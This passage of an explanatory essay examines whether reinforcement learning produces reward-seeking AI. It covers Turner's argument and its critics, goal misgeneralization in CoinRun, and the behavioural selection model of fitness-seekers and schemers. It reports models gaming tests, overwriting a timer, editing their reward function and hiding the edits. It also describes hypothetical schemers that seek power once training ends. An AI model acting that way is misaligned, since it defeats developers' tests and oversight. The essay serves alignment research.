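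Much of this is right, since the working definition of pursuit is also about what a system would do, and Ward's test is about the same resilience. But reliable success is not a good measure of pursuit, because a system can have either without the other. If the engineer always places the reward wherever the habit program is about to turn, the program will succeed in every maze without pursuing the reward. Now suppose the reward is on the left and someone posts a false notice that it has moved to the right. A planner that trusts the notice will turn right because it is pursuing the reward, and will therefore miss it.

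Dennett can accept both examples if his view is about prediction in general, including the prediction of mistakes. If we treat the planner as an agent that wants the reward and believes the notice, we predict that it will turn right, so its failure confirms the interpretation. The examples do refute the simpler view that pursuit is nothing more than success under many conditions.

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Their definition doesn't mention any environment, but the environment determines which histories are possible, so the same goal can require a left turn in one maze and a right turn in another. While the maze stays the same, an observer sees only the left turn. Intervening, by changing one thing, such as the maze, while keeping the others fixed, produces evidence that the original correlation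 didn't contain.

Suppose the reward was on the left during training. The four programs would respond differently to two notices, assuming that all but the habit program can read them:

| Program | Turn with no notice | Turn if a notice says that the reward is now on the right | Turn if a notice says that the installation decision is already final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit program | Left | Left | Left |
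| Planner | Left | Right | Left |
| Avoider | Right | Left | Right |
| Complier | Left | Right | Either way |

The notice about the reward separates the habit program from the planner and the complier. After this notice, the avoider and the habit program both turn left, but this is a change only for the avoider, so the observer has to compare turns before and after the notice to tell them apart. The notice about the installation decision separates the planner from the complier, because the complier no longer has a reason to collect the reward.

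These results don't depend on whether the notice about the reward is true. If it is false, the planner and the complier miss the reward and the avoider collects it by accident, so a tally of rewards would rank the avoider above the planner. If the engineer moves the reward without posting a notice, none of the four programs should change its turn. If one does, it must be detecting the reward in some way the engineer hadn't noticed.

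Such tests are limited because even a program that can read a notice may not believe it, and because each notice separates only the motives the observer has thought of. A program that collects rewards to please the engineer, for example, would look like a planner until someone told it that she no longer cared whether it did. Researchers have begun to run belief-changing tests on language models, where these difficulties are more serious than in a maze.

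Nobody can test a system in every situation, so it also helps to know its mechanism. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* considers a chameleon that catches flies with its tongue, apparently because it wants to eat them. According to the essay, if we found that a fairly simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, thoughtful people would conclude that the chameleon wasn't pursuing a goal after all. This discovery would change what we should expect in situations we haven't observed, even if, as a follower of Dennett might reply, it changes nothing about how well the chameleon catches flies. A chameleon with only this mechanism would presumably keep shooting its tongue at flies it had found to be inedible, whereas one that wanted a meal would stop.

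*There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, reaches a similar point starting from Dennett's view. It suggests that we could require an interpretation of a system as an agent to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and adds that building such an interpretation takes assumptions about the system's cognitive architecture. An engineer can sometimes check these assumptions by intervening inside the program. If she changes the planner's stored location from left to right and posts no notice, the planner should turn right. She can't do the same to the habit program, because it has no stored location. She could reverse its bias to make it turn right, but it would then keep turning right whatever location a notice gave for the reward.

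## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

The engineer can investigate a finished maze program by posting notices or editing what it has stored. *Reward is not the optimization target* is about what kind of program reinforcement learning is likely to produce. Turner, who did his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, says he used to believe, like many authorities in the field, that a trained agent tries to maximize its reward. His argument against this belief starts from the role of reward in the training equations.

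### The policy-gradient update

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust a policy's parameters directly, according to how well its actions turned out. GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task, belongs to this family. The simplest member is REINFORCE. Suppose a policy with parameters θ takes action a in situation s with probability π(a | s), and the action earns reward r. REINFORCE then changes the parameters by

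Δθ = α r ∇ log π(a | s).

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) points in the direction that most quickly makes the action just taken more likely, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The reward multiplies this step, so a positive reward makes the action more likely, a negative reward makes it less likely, and a reward of zero leaves the parameters unchanged.

Suppose the maze program has a single parameter θ and turns left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient is 1 − p after a left turn and −p after a right turn. The program starts with θ = 0, so p is 50%. If α is 1, the first left turn raises θ to 0.5 and p to 62%, and the second raises θ to 0.88 and p to 71%. Right turns earn no reward, so they leave θ unchanged.

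A run ends in a left turn with probability p, and θ then rises by α(1 − p), so the average change per run is αp(1 − p). The program's expected reward is p, and the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The average update is therefore α times the slope of expected reward, which is why textbooks say that the method maximizes reward. But r appears only in the engineer's update, after the run is over. The program computes its turn from θ alone, and nothing in the equation requires the program to receive the reward or represent it internally.

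### Pizza and trash

Turner illustrates the argument with the example of going for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite triggers reward in your brain, which then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see your friends. None of these thoughts is about reward. If you had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would have strengthened that thought, and over time you might have become someone who acts for the sake of reward.

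Turner also uses the example to define a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. The definition is based on choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes it sound like something any agent would want. In a second example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot may learn that the button changes its parameters, but training has strengthened its tendency to notice, pick up and throw away trash, and Turner sees no reason why knowing about the button should make the robot want to press it. If the robot wants trash put away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons and less trash would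 end up in the bin. It might still seize control of the button to stop anyone from changing its goals, as Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope points out, and an observer could easily mistake that for a desire for reward.

This reasoning assumes that the robot acquires its interest in trash first. If it happened to hit the button early in training, the update would make it more likely to do so again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences.

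The examples also oversimplify the update. Turner originally claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but he corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. The gradient changes whichever parameters would make the action more likely, whether or not they helped produce it. The maze program first turned left by chance, so it had no left-seeking computation to strengthen, and the update created a new bias toward turning left. Knowing which computations preceded a reward therefore gives only a rough idea of what training will produce.

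### Three claims

Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" makes three claims, which need different kinds of support. The essay listed two of them, and in December 2025 Turner distinguished a third that appears throughout it.

One claim is that it is not true by definition that a trained agent's target is reward. The habit program is enough to show this, because reinforcement learning produced it and it earns the maximum reward, yet it pursues nothing. Anyone who thinks a particular system seeks reward therefore has to argue for it from the details of that system and its training.

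Turner also argues that reward functions don't express goals. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, while a reward, on his account, is part of a schedule for strengthening some behaviours and weakening others. His best example is potential shaping. To speed up learning, a designer might give a robot 0.6 points for entering the hallway and 0.4 for leaving the building, without thinking that entering the hallway matters more.

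This claim is harder to accept without qualification. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit the reward to people's comparisons of answers, so the reward does estimate how good people think an answer is. Turner's point still holds for the reward's role during training, when it only scales the updates to the network.

The remaining claim is a prediction that trained systems will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. It doesn't follow from the other two. A system could become a reward optimizer even though reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee it, and Turner accepts that reward *can* be an agent's target. He expects intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in it, as people do. In a footnote he guesses that most people, offered pleasure without the pizza or pizza without the pleasure, would take the pleasure unless they were very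 hungry. He adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to reward in the brain, but the guess fits poorly with his main example.

### Selecting for reward and everything that comes with it

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that, by the same reasoning, natural selection should have produced organisms that want fitness, and it didn't. This counterexample shows that the inference is invalid as a general rule, but not how often its conclusion is true. The two cases also differ if the network has read about reward, since ancestral humans had never heard of fitness.

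Turner's more specific answer is that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Every update that favours getting the reward then equally favours reaching the goal and approaching red things. A reward optimizer would have no advantage over an agent that likes red. Turner also asks why anyone would expect a robot that tidies a blue room to learn to seek reward, when they wouldn't expect it to learn to seek blue walls.

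Counting bits doesn't help choose among these candidates. If red objects and rewards are always in the same place, every bit the parameters carry about the reward's location is also a bit about the red object's location.

The count measures how much the rewards shaped the program, while Turner's claim is about what kind of thing they shaped. The same rewards could give one program a habit of turning left and set the stored destination in another program that could already plan a route. The count would be 1 bit for both, but only the second program would be aiming at anything. So a large count wouldn't refute Turner's claim, and the low limit on how many bits rewards can add doesn't support it.

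### Gwern's network that follows the reward

The essayist Gwern has argued that a broad range of algorithms do optimize reward, and that a training method that doesn't plan can still produce a network that plans. His example resembles the maze. A simple network with no inputs learns through REINFORCE that the left arm gives reward, and training stops. If someone then swaps the arms, the network keeps choosing left, as Turner would expect.

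A *recurrent* network carries an internal state from one choice to the next. One can be trained with the history of its rewards as an input while the experimenter occasionally swaps the arms. It then learns to treat a run of failures as evidence of a swap. After training ends and its parameters are frozen, the network still responds to a swap, choosing the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, before switching.

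Switching arms after five failures in a row is sensible. Suppose the better arm pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that the arms are swapped before one run in a thousand. Each failure is then four times as likely if the arms have been swapped. After a long series of successes, a statistician would put the probability of a swap at about 30% after four failures in a row and 63% after the fifth.

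This network's choices depend on what it has evidence for, so by the working definition it pursues the reward, or at least high values of the input that reports it. If someone fed it a false history, it would choose according to the false numbers. Gwern adds that a network with an input identifying the better arm would learn to use it and could switch arms without a single failure, like the program that reads a notice at the entrance to the maze.

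The example shows that a training method that doesn't plan can produce a network that does. It doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Choosing between two arms involves no task apart from getting the reward, so nobody can separate the two and test which the network prefers.

### Planners and their targets

Some algorithms compute their actions from rewards directly. *Value iteration* keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from the states that can follow it:

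V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the state that action a leads to and γ is the discount factor. A large reward in a distant state first raises the value of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, until it affects the choice of action far away. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 100 that comes after twenty steps of delay adds about 36 to the value of the starting state.

Turner agrees that an agent that chooses by such a table has reward as its target, but he argues that the mathematical guarantees don't apply to realistic agents. If they did, he says, your brain's learning algorithm could force you to cross the world for cocaine because cocaine is extremely rewarding. The guarantees for agents that learn by trial and error hold only if the agents keep trying every action, and an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

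Gwern replies that an agent with a model of the world doesn't need to try everything, because it can work out what an action would lead to. A mouse has to visit the old location of the cheese a few times before it stops going there, but a person who hears that the cheese has moved can go straight to the new place. In the same discussion, a cognitive neuroscientist who has studied dopamine makes the related objection that people already optimize for reward, though badly, and that more capable planners would do it better. Some people would refuse a machine that simulates a perfect life, which seems to contradict his view. He suggests that they imagine the grief they would cause their families so vividly that it outweighs the pleasures they fail to imagine.

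AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is a harder case. It searches through possible continuations and favors those that lead to good positions. The reward comes only at the end of the game, so for most positions the search relies on a network that has learned to estimate who will win. Gwern thinks AlphaZero's target is winning. Turner says the system as a whole doesn't optimize reward, because it relies so heavily on the learned estimates. He accepts that a program that searches all the way to the reward does optimize it, as does AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

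Suppose someone freezes AlphaZero's network and reverses the final scores, so that losing earns the reward. The program would keep heading for positions the network had learned to rate highly, and would try to lose only once its search could reach the end of the game. The network's estimates worked as beliefs about the reward while training kept correcting them. Once frozen, they steer the program toward what used to be rewarded, which is the pattern Turner describes in people and robots.

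Another commenter traces much of the dispute to the phrase "the agent's optimization target", which can refer to the target of the learning algorithm or the target of the policy it produces. For REINFORCE, the algorithm's target is expected reward, but the policy may have a different target or none. On this view, researchers can say that reinforcement learning maximizes reward, just as biologists can say that evolution optimizes fitness, as long as they don't attribute the same aim to the policy or the organism. This seems the best way to state the matter, and it doesn't affect Turner's prediction about trained policies.

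### The restriction of 2023

In September 2023, Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* saying that it addresses the "model-free policy gradient setting", and gave REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO) as examples. A *model-free* method updates the policy without using a model of how the environment responds to actions, while a *model-based* method can use such a model to plan.

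Gwern thinks the restriction to model-free methods leaves little of the essay's argument, since it excludes people, who plan, and language models, which have learned from the writings of people who plan. But developers commonly fine-tune language models with PPO, GRPO and similar methods, which are model-free in Turner's sense. Turner applies the term to the training method, while Gwern applies it to the trained model. Turner also says that only the essay's analysis was limited to model-free methods and that its lesson applies more widely, though probably not to systems that get most of their performance by searching directly for reward.

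If both descriptions of language models are right, a model-free method is training a model that may already be able to plan. The update doesn't require such a model to seek reward, but Gwern's recurrent network shows that the update doesn't prevent it either. Whether the model seeks reward depends on what it was like before the rewards began and on which of its tendencies were rewarded.

### Reward hacking and specification gaming

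By 2025, language models were regularly cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his argument. He replied in an essay on 19 December 2025 that *reward hacking*, the common term for such cheating, covers two kinds of behaviour. He traces the double meaning to a 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

In *reward optimization*, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. It might overwrite its reward function to always return the largest possible number, or search for whatever strange input its reward model scores highest. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended solution that scores well. Suppose a user asks a model for a function that sorts lists, and three automatic tests will check it. The model games the specification if it writes a function that returns the three expected answers without sorting anything. It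 may simply have learned to write code that passes tests, without pursuing the score for its own sake.

Formal definitions of reward hacking usually don't refer to motives. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward and, as a result, performing poorly on the true reward. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. These definitions apply whether the behavior comes from a habit or a plan. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward function in training from cheating on a task set by a prompt. It notes that the first can't be diagnosed from the model alone, because the diagnosis depends on which reward function trained it.

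Turner describes what researchers had observed by then as almost pure specification gaming. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* fits that description, since it reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning learned a wide range of hacks but developed only a weak drive to use them.

Changing a reward function isn't always easy to distinguish from changing its inputs. In one case a reader raised, a model asked to make a function run faster instead overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. This looks like reward tampering, but one answer is that the timer's reading is an input to the reward function, like the image from a camera pointed at the robot's bin, so the model left the function itself unchanged. That distinction is reasonable, but a model pursuing reward and a model trying to appear fast might both overwrite the timer.

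Some readers doubted that the distinction matters in practice, because a model that does whatever would score well under an untampered reward function will cause much the same trouble whatever it ultimately wants. The distinction does matter when the model gets access to the scoring process. A developer who expects a true reward optimizer has to protect the computer that stores the reward, while one who expects specification gaming has to write better tests. Readers also thought that reinforcement learning might produce fitness-seekers, which care about something close to reward but not about the stored number.

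### Edits to a reward function

Turner's main experimental evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one, by altering a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, a situation they had not trained it on.

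Turner reports that the model modified its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, while Denison and colleagues report 45 of 32,768. In 7 of those 45, the model also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A comparison model that had not gone through the series never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

The higher figure, about one trial in 730, is still very low, as Turner would predict for a system that doesn't care about its reward signal. But the experiment supports him less than his summary suggests. The series rewarded smaller kinds of cheating, and the model went on to a more serious kind that nobody had trained it in. The few edits don't show that it wanted reward, though, because it had already learned to alter a checklist that determined its score and may have been doing the same thing to another file. The trials without an edit are also ambiguous, since a model that wanted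 reward might leave the code alone because it hadn't noticed the opportunity or expected to be caught.

Turner himself says researchers don't know how to reliably test why a model took an action. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase it learned from texts about AI. It might also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

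### The argument Turner withdrew

In the same December 2025 essay, Turner gave up one of his reasons for doubting that systems would seek reward. He had argued that a desire for reward could become a system's main goal only if training strengthened it early, before other goals took hold. Early in training, a system would know nothing about reward and so would have no reward-directed thoughts to strengthen. People similarly come to love their friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

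Language models have read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before they receive any reward. Turner says he didn't understand language models well enough in 2022 and was picturing a robot that starts with no prior knowledge. The comparison with the blue room fails for language models because their training text contains many descriptions of AI systems trying to get reward and presumably very few of AI systems trying to be near blue walls.

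The update equation shows how much a head start can matter. Suppose that a model begins each attempt either by thinking about how the attempt will be scored or by thinking only about the task, and that a single parameter sets the odds. Let p be the share of attempts that begin with the score, and let d be the extra reward that such attempts earn on average. By the same calculation as in the maze, the parameter rises by αdp(1 − p) per attempt on average, and p rises by about

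αd p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, its growth is proportional to its square, so rare thoughts spread extremely slowly. A thought that starts in one attempt in a million would take more than 9,000 times as long to reach half of all attempts as one that starts in one in a hundred. Real networks have many parameters and share them among many thoughts, so these figures shouldn't be taken literally. If thinking about the score earns nothing extra, d is zero and the update doesn't, on average, make that thought more common, which favours Turner.

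Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, and gives two further reasons. A model that has learned the stereotype of the clever AI that always wants its reward may come to see itself as a clever AI and behave like the stereotype. It also seems easy to give a language model almost any priority, including reward. A developer could tell it to maximize reward. To make that priority permanent, Turner suggests, the developer could train the model on answers it generated with the instruction, leaving the instruction out during training.

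### Two predictions

He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer *spontaneously*, and has set out what would prove him wrong. It would take a published result from a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication. The system would have to meet three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
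- The preference comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximize reward or from training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns rewards.

His second prediction is that even if such a system appears, nobody will show that the rewards alone were responsible. To refute it, researchers would have to meet the same conditions and also rule out imitation of what the model had read about AI. They could do this by training a model on text that never mentions AI and getting the same result, or by reliably removing the stereotype of the badly behaved AI and finding that the preference remains. A credible analysis that traced the preference to training dynamics would also count.

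The conditions are strict, and a model could be strongly motivated by reward without meeting them. A model that chose the reward 60% of the time would not meet them, nor would one that worked only for high scores but never had a chance to interfere with the scoring. The condition about influencing the signal is also ambiguous, because Turner excludes specification gaming but includes deceiving whatever assigns the reward. If a model adds confident comments to a failed solution and a grader passes it, that could count as either.

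## Different motivations that earn the same reward

Agents trained on the video game CoinRun are a real counterpart to Turner's imaginary agent, whose goal is also the only red object around. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train neural networks to play the game, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. But in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so running to the right earned the same reward as looking for the coin.

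The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in their 2023 paper *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. They think the agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

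Langosco and colleagues compared their trained agent with a different baseline, an agent that can't see the coin and gets it only by accident. The trained agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have had some influence on it. Running right may also be closer to a habit than to a goal, although it required different jumps in every level.

A little variety in training removes most of the ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a paper from the following year, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

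Armstrong and colleagues promote their own proprietary method, which needs even less information. Their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving rewards, and produced two hypotheses about what it had been rewarded for earlier, reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. The choice provided one bit of information that 200 million steps of ordinary training had not, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end during that training.

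When rewards favour two goals equally, something else must determine which one a system pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The rewards had favoured colour and shape equally, so the preference for colour must have come from the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others.

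Two parts of one system can even learn different objectives from the same reward. PPO trains a *critic*, which estimates future reward, alongside the policy. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it all 114 times, leaving the place the critic rated most highly.

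These were small game-playing agents without pretraining, so the experiments show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often they happen in language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the coin agent as a famous case of right outputs for the wrong reasons, then tests language models by changing what they believe about rewards.

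### The behavioural selection model

A language model could have many motives besides running right. To predict which motives training favours, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed the *behavioural selection model* in 2025. They treat a trained system as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it produces cause training to select it.

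Suppose a developer trains a coding agent and rewards it for passing automatic tests and for a high score from a reward model that reads its answers. The consequences of an answer form a chain:

answer → passed tests and reward-model score → reward → reinforcement → influence in deployment → long-term consequences.

Passed tests and a good score raise the reward, and the reward leads the training procedure to reinforce the patterns behind the answer. Those patterns then have more influence on what the model does when the developer puts it to work. That influence could in turn bring about something much later, such as power for the model. A pattern can aim at almost any point on this chain and still choose the same answer. Three families of motives do well:

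- **Fitness-seekers** want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want something that influence in deployment would help them achieve, such as long-term power, and earn high scores as a means to it.
- **Kludges** are combinations of narrower drives, such as making tests pass and pleasing the user, that together earn high scores on the tasks used in training.

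Turner's view of reward as reinforcement suggests that training produces a kludge. An agent in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues resembled one. It earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

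Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, draws an analogy with evolution in which natural selection continues for vastly longer while human technology stands still. The people who came to dominate might value spreading their genes for its own sake, they might simply want as many children as possible, or they might raise large families to gain supporters for some long-term project. All three kinds of people would have many descendants, so counting descendants wouldn't distinguish them.

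Flawed tests don't distinguish the three families either. Suppose one of the coding agent's tests rejects correct code. A fitness-seeker writes special code for that test because it wants the reward, a schemer because it wants to be deployed, and a kludge because it has a drive to make tests pass. An agent that only wants to write correct code loses reward. Some developers try to prevent this with *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training to exploit flaws in the scoring. A model that wants to follow instructions can then exploit them too. In *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 Redwood Research essay, Mallen accepts that this can help models with well-intentioned motives earn close to the maximum reward.

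If training reweights patterns the way selection reweighted the aphids, it doesn't change the odds between two equally rewarded motives. Suppose three patterns earn the same reward: a kludge that starts with 6% of the influence on the model's actions, a reward-seeking pattern with 3% and a scheming pattern with 1%. Patterns that earn less share the other 90%. Once selection has eliminated those, the three have 60%, 30% and 10%. The distribution has moved by log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, but the odds among the three are still 6 to 3 to 1.

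An early lead can matter even more under gradient updates, as it did for the rare thoughts about scoring. When two patterns earn the same reward, the more common one can increase its lead because it produces more of the attempts that training reinforces.

### What makes one motive likelier than another

The starting shares act as a *prior*, a probability for each motive before accounting for the rewards. The behavioural selection model doesn't provide a prior, so its predictions depend on separate arguments about which motives a network is likely to acquire.

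Pretraining makes some motives much easier to acquire. The CoinRun agent had no concept of reward, but a language model does. Carlsmith argues that any model capable of scheming will need to understand its task, its reward process and ideas such as honesty, whatever its goals are. Turning one of these concepts into a goal might then require little more than specifying which one. Picking one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, would take 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is a twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. By this reasoning, reward would be an easy goal to acquire, but so would helpfulness.

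The argument assumes that the network has something like a slot that can hold any concept. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes this. A network with such a slot would have to keep machinery for countless goals that it never pursues, while a network specialized for its training tasks could use the same capacity to score better. If that is right, the network may have no such slot for a 50-bit label to fill, and a kludge becomes more likely.

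Simplicity seems to favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, since fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single aim that applies everywhere. Redwood Research suggests that training may favour widely applicable patterns because it reinforces them in more situations. Schemers might have a further advantage. Almost any long-term goal would give them a reason to score well, so training could settle on a very simple one.

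Carlsmith doubts that this last advantage is large. He supposes that a model uses 1% of its capacity for 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes up 0.0001% of the capacity, so avoiding one saves at most that much.

A schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out that scoring well serves its long-term goal, and to keep checking whether it is time to stop cooperating. If a network can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and the decision to score well takes ten of them, the schemer uses 0.1% of its steps on that decision. That is a thousand times the proportion of parameters it saved. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and it compares proportions of different resources. A model with a memory might also make the decision only once.

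Even a small disadvantage counts against schemers if it lowers their scores, because they then earn less reward than the other families. A disadvantage that doesn't lower their scores may still make schemers less likely. Redwood Research argues that the part of a schemer's reasoning that never affects its behaviour in training could gradually disappear. For example, a model that never finds a reason to stop seeking high scores may lose its reasoning about the further goal they served, and end up seeking high scores for their own sake.

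### Counting possible motives

A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, while a model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. According to the *counting argument*, this means that more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith is wary of moving from numbers to probabilities in this way. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio is much less useful for guessing where Bob had dinner if he might strongly prefer Mexican food. Training might likewise favour one family of motives over another. He relies instead on a version of the argument he calls "hazy", in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously. In 2023 he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that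 is somewhat more capable than people, understands its own situation, and was trained with ordinary methods on long, realistic tasks.

AI Optimists reply that the same argument would imply that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that gets the 992 examples right gets most of the others wrong. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail, but it didn't. Training could also have reached the bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and these networks often had parameters close to those that ordinary training finds.

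This is a good objection to counting functions and treating them all as equally likely, but a weaker reason to expect the intended motive. The CoinRun agent also generalized well to levels it had never seen, and it still ran past the coin. We can learn little about a system's motive from its success on new problems of the same kind if all the possible motives would have succeeded.

Equal probabilities also depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is

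- 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random,
- 1/2 if we choose a random radius and then a random point on it for the chord to cross at a right angle,
- 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, but "a random chord" doesn't specify which set. "A random goal" doesn't either, so the shares of 6%, 3% and 1% in the example above are also arbitrary.

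One commenter objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of dividing the possibilities. The post's author replies that most of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse might produce a blob of brain without legs, yet natural selection readily produces legs. The author still accepts that counting possibilities provides some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the further it is from how training works. That seems right, and it applies equally to assigning friendly and unfriendly goals even odds.

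AI Optimists also doubt that a system has one precise motive. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is after flies or little black dots, since either aim would have fed its ancestors equally well. AI Optimists answer that there is no exact fact of the matter, and that a system is aimed at the right thing in every practical sense if it behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. This answer depends heavily on what those situations are. The frog's exact aim makes no difference while it is surrounded by flies, but it determines whether the frog will eat black beads that someone flicks past it.

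### Several ways to seek reward

Even "pursues reward" covers more than one motive. An *episode* is the set of actions that share a reward, such as all the steps of one programming task. A model that seeks reward on the episode tries to raise that shared score, but not the score of the next task. If another copy of the model receives a separate reward for finding mistakes, it has no reason to protect the first copy.

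A model might instead want each individual action to receive as much reinforcement as possible. In basic policy-gradient methods, the strength of an action's reinforcement depends on its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Language models commonly receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, so a model that seeks return on the action behaves the same as one that seeks reward on the episode. Their behaviour differs if a developer reinforces each step only by its own score. A model that seeks a high total will give up 1 point on the first step to gain 3 on the last, but a model that seeks reinforcement of each action won't. This training method favours the second model, even though its total is lower.

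A third kind of fitness-seeker aims to have its own patterns influence the deployed model, and will give up reward to achieve this. During training it may behave exactly like a reward-seeker, because scoring highly is usually how a model gets deployed. Redwood Research suggests telling them apart with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for behaviour that will make them less willing to deploy it.

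| What the model wants | If it believes the offer in an honest test | If it learns that training has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Takes the reward | Unclear |
| Influence in deployment | Refuses, to avoid being withdrawn | Tries to keep its influence |
| Long-term power (a schemer) | Refuses, if it still needs to be deployed | Seeks power when it expects to succeed |
| Passing tests (one drive in a kludge) | Depends on whether the behaviour resembles passing tests | Keeps trying to pass tests |

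These cases are idealized, and a real model could have mixed motives. The offer might also fail to distinguish between the motives, since a reward-seeker may suspect that the developers will interrupt it before it collects anything. If developers train against whatever the test exposes, they may end up with a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers, or with a model that wants influence and knows to refuse them.

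The entry is "unclear" because wanting reward doesn't settle what a model will do once it expects no more reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a model that has wanted high reward throughout training and then finds convincing evidence that nobody will reward it again. It might act on the remote chance that it is still in training. It might fall back on other, previously weak drives. Or it might reflect on what it wants, with results that are hard to predict from its behavior in training.

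Critics of the behavioural selection model have pointed out that it omits this kind of reflection. Mallen agrees, and says that reflection and deliberation might be the main source of an AI's motives. He still considers the model useful in the short to medium term, because motives that produce the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. He also compares AI systems with people, whose motives owe much to culture as well as to natural selection. AI systems that keep memories and exchange messages could influence one another's motives in a similar way, so one might develop a motive during deployment that no reward had favoured.

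## Tests that change what a model believes is rewarded

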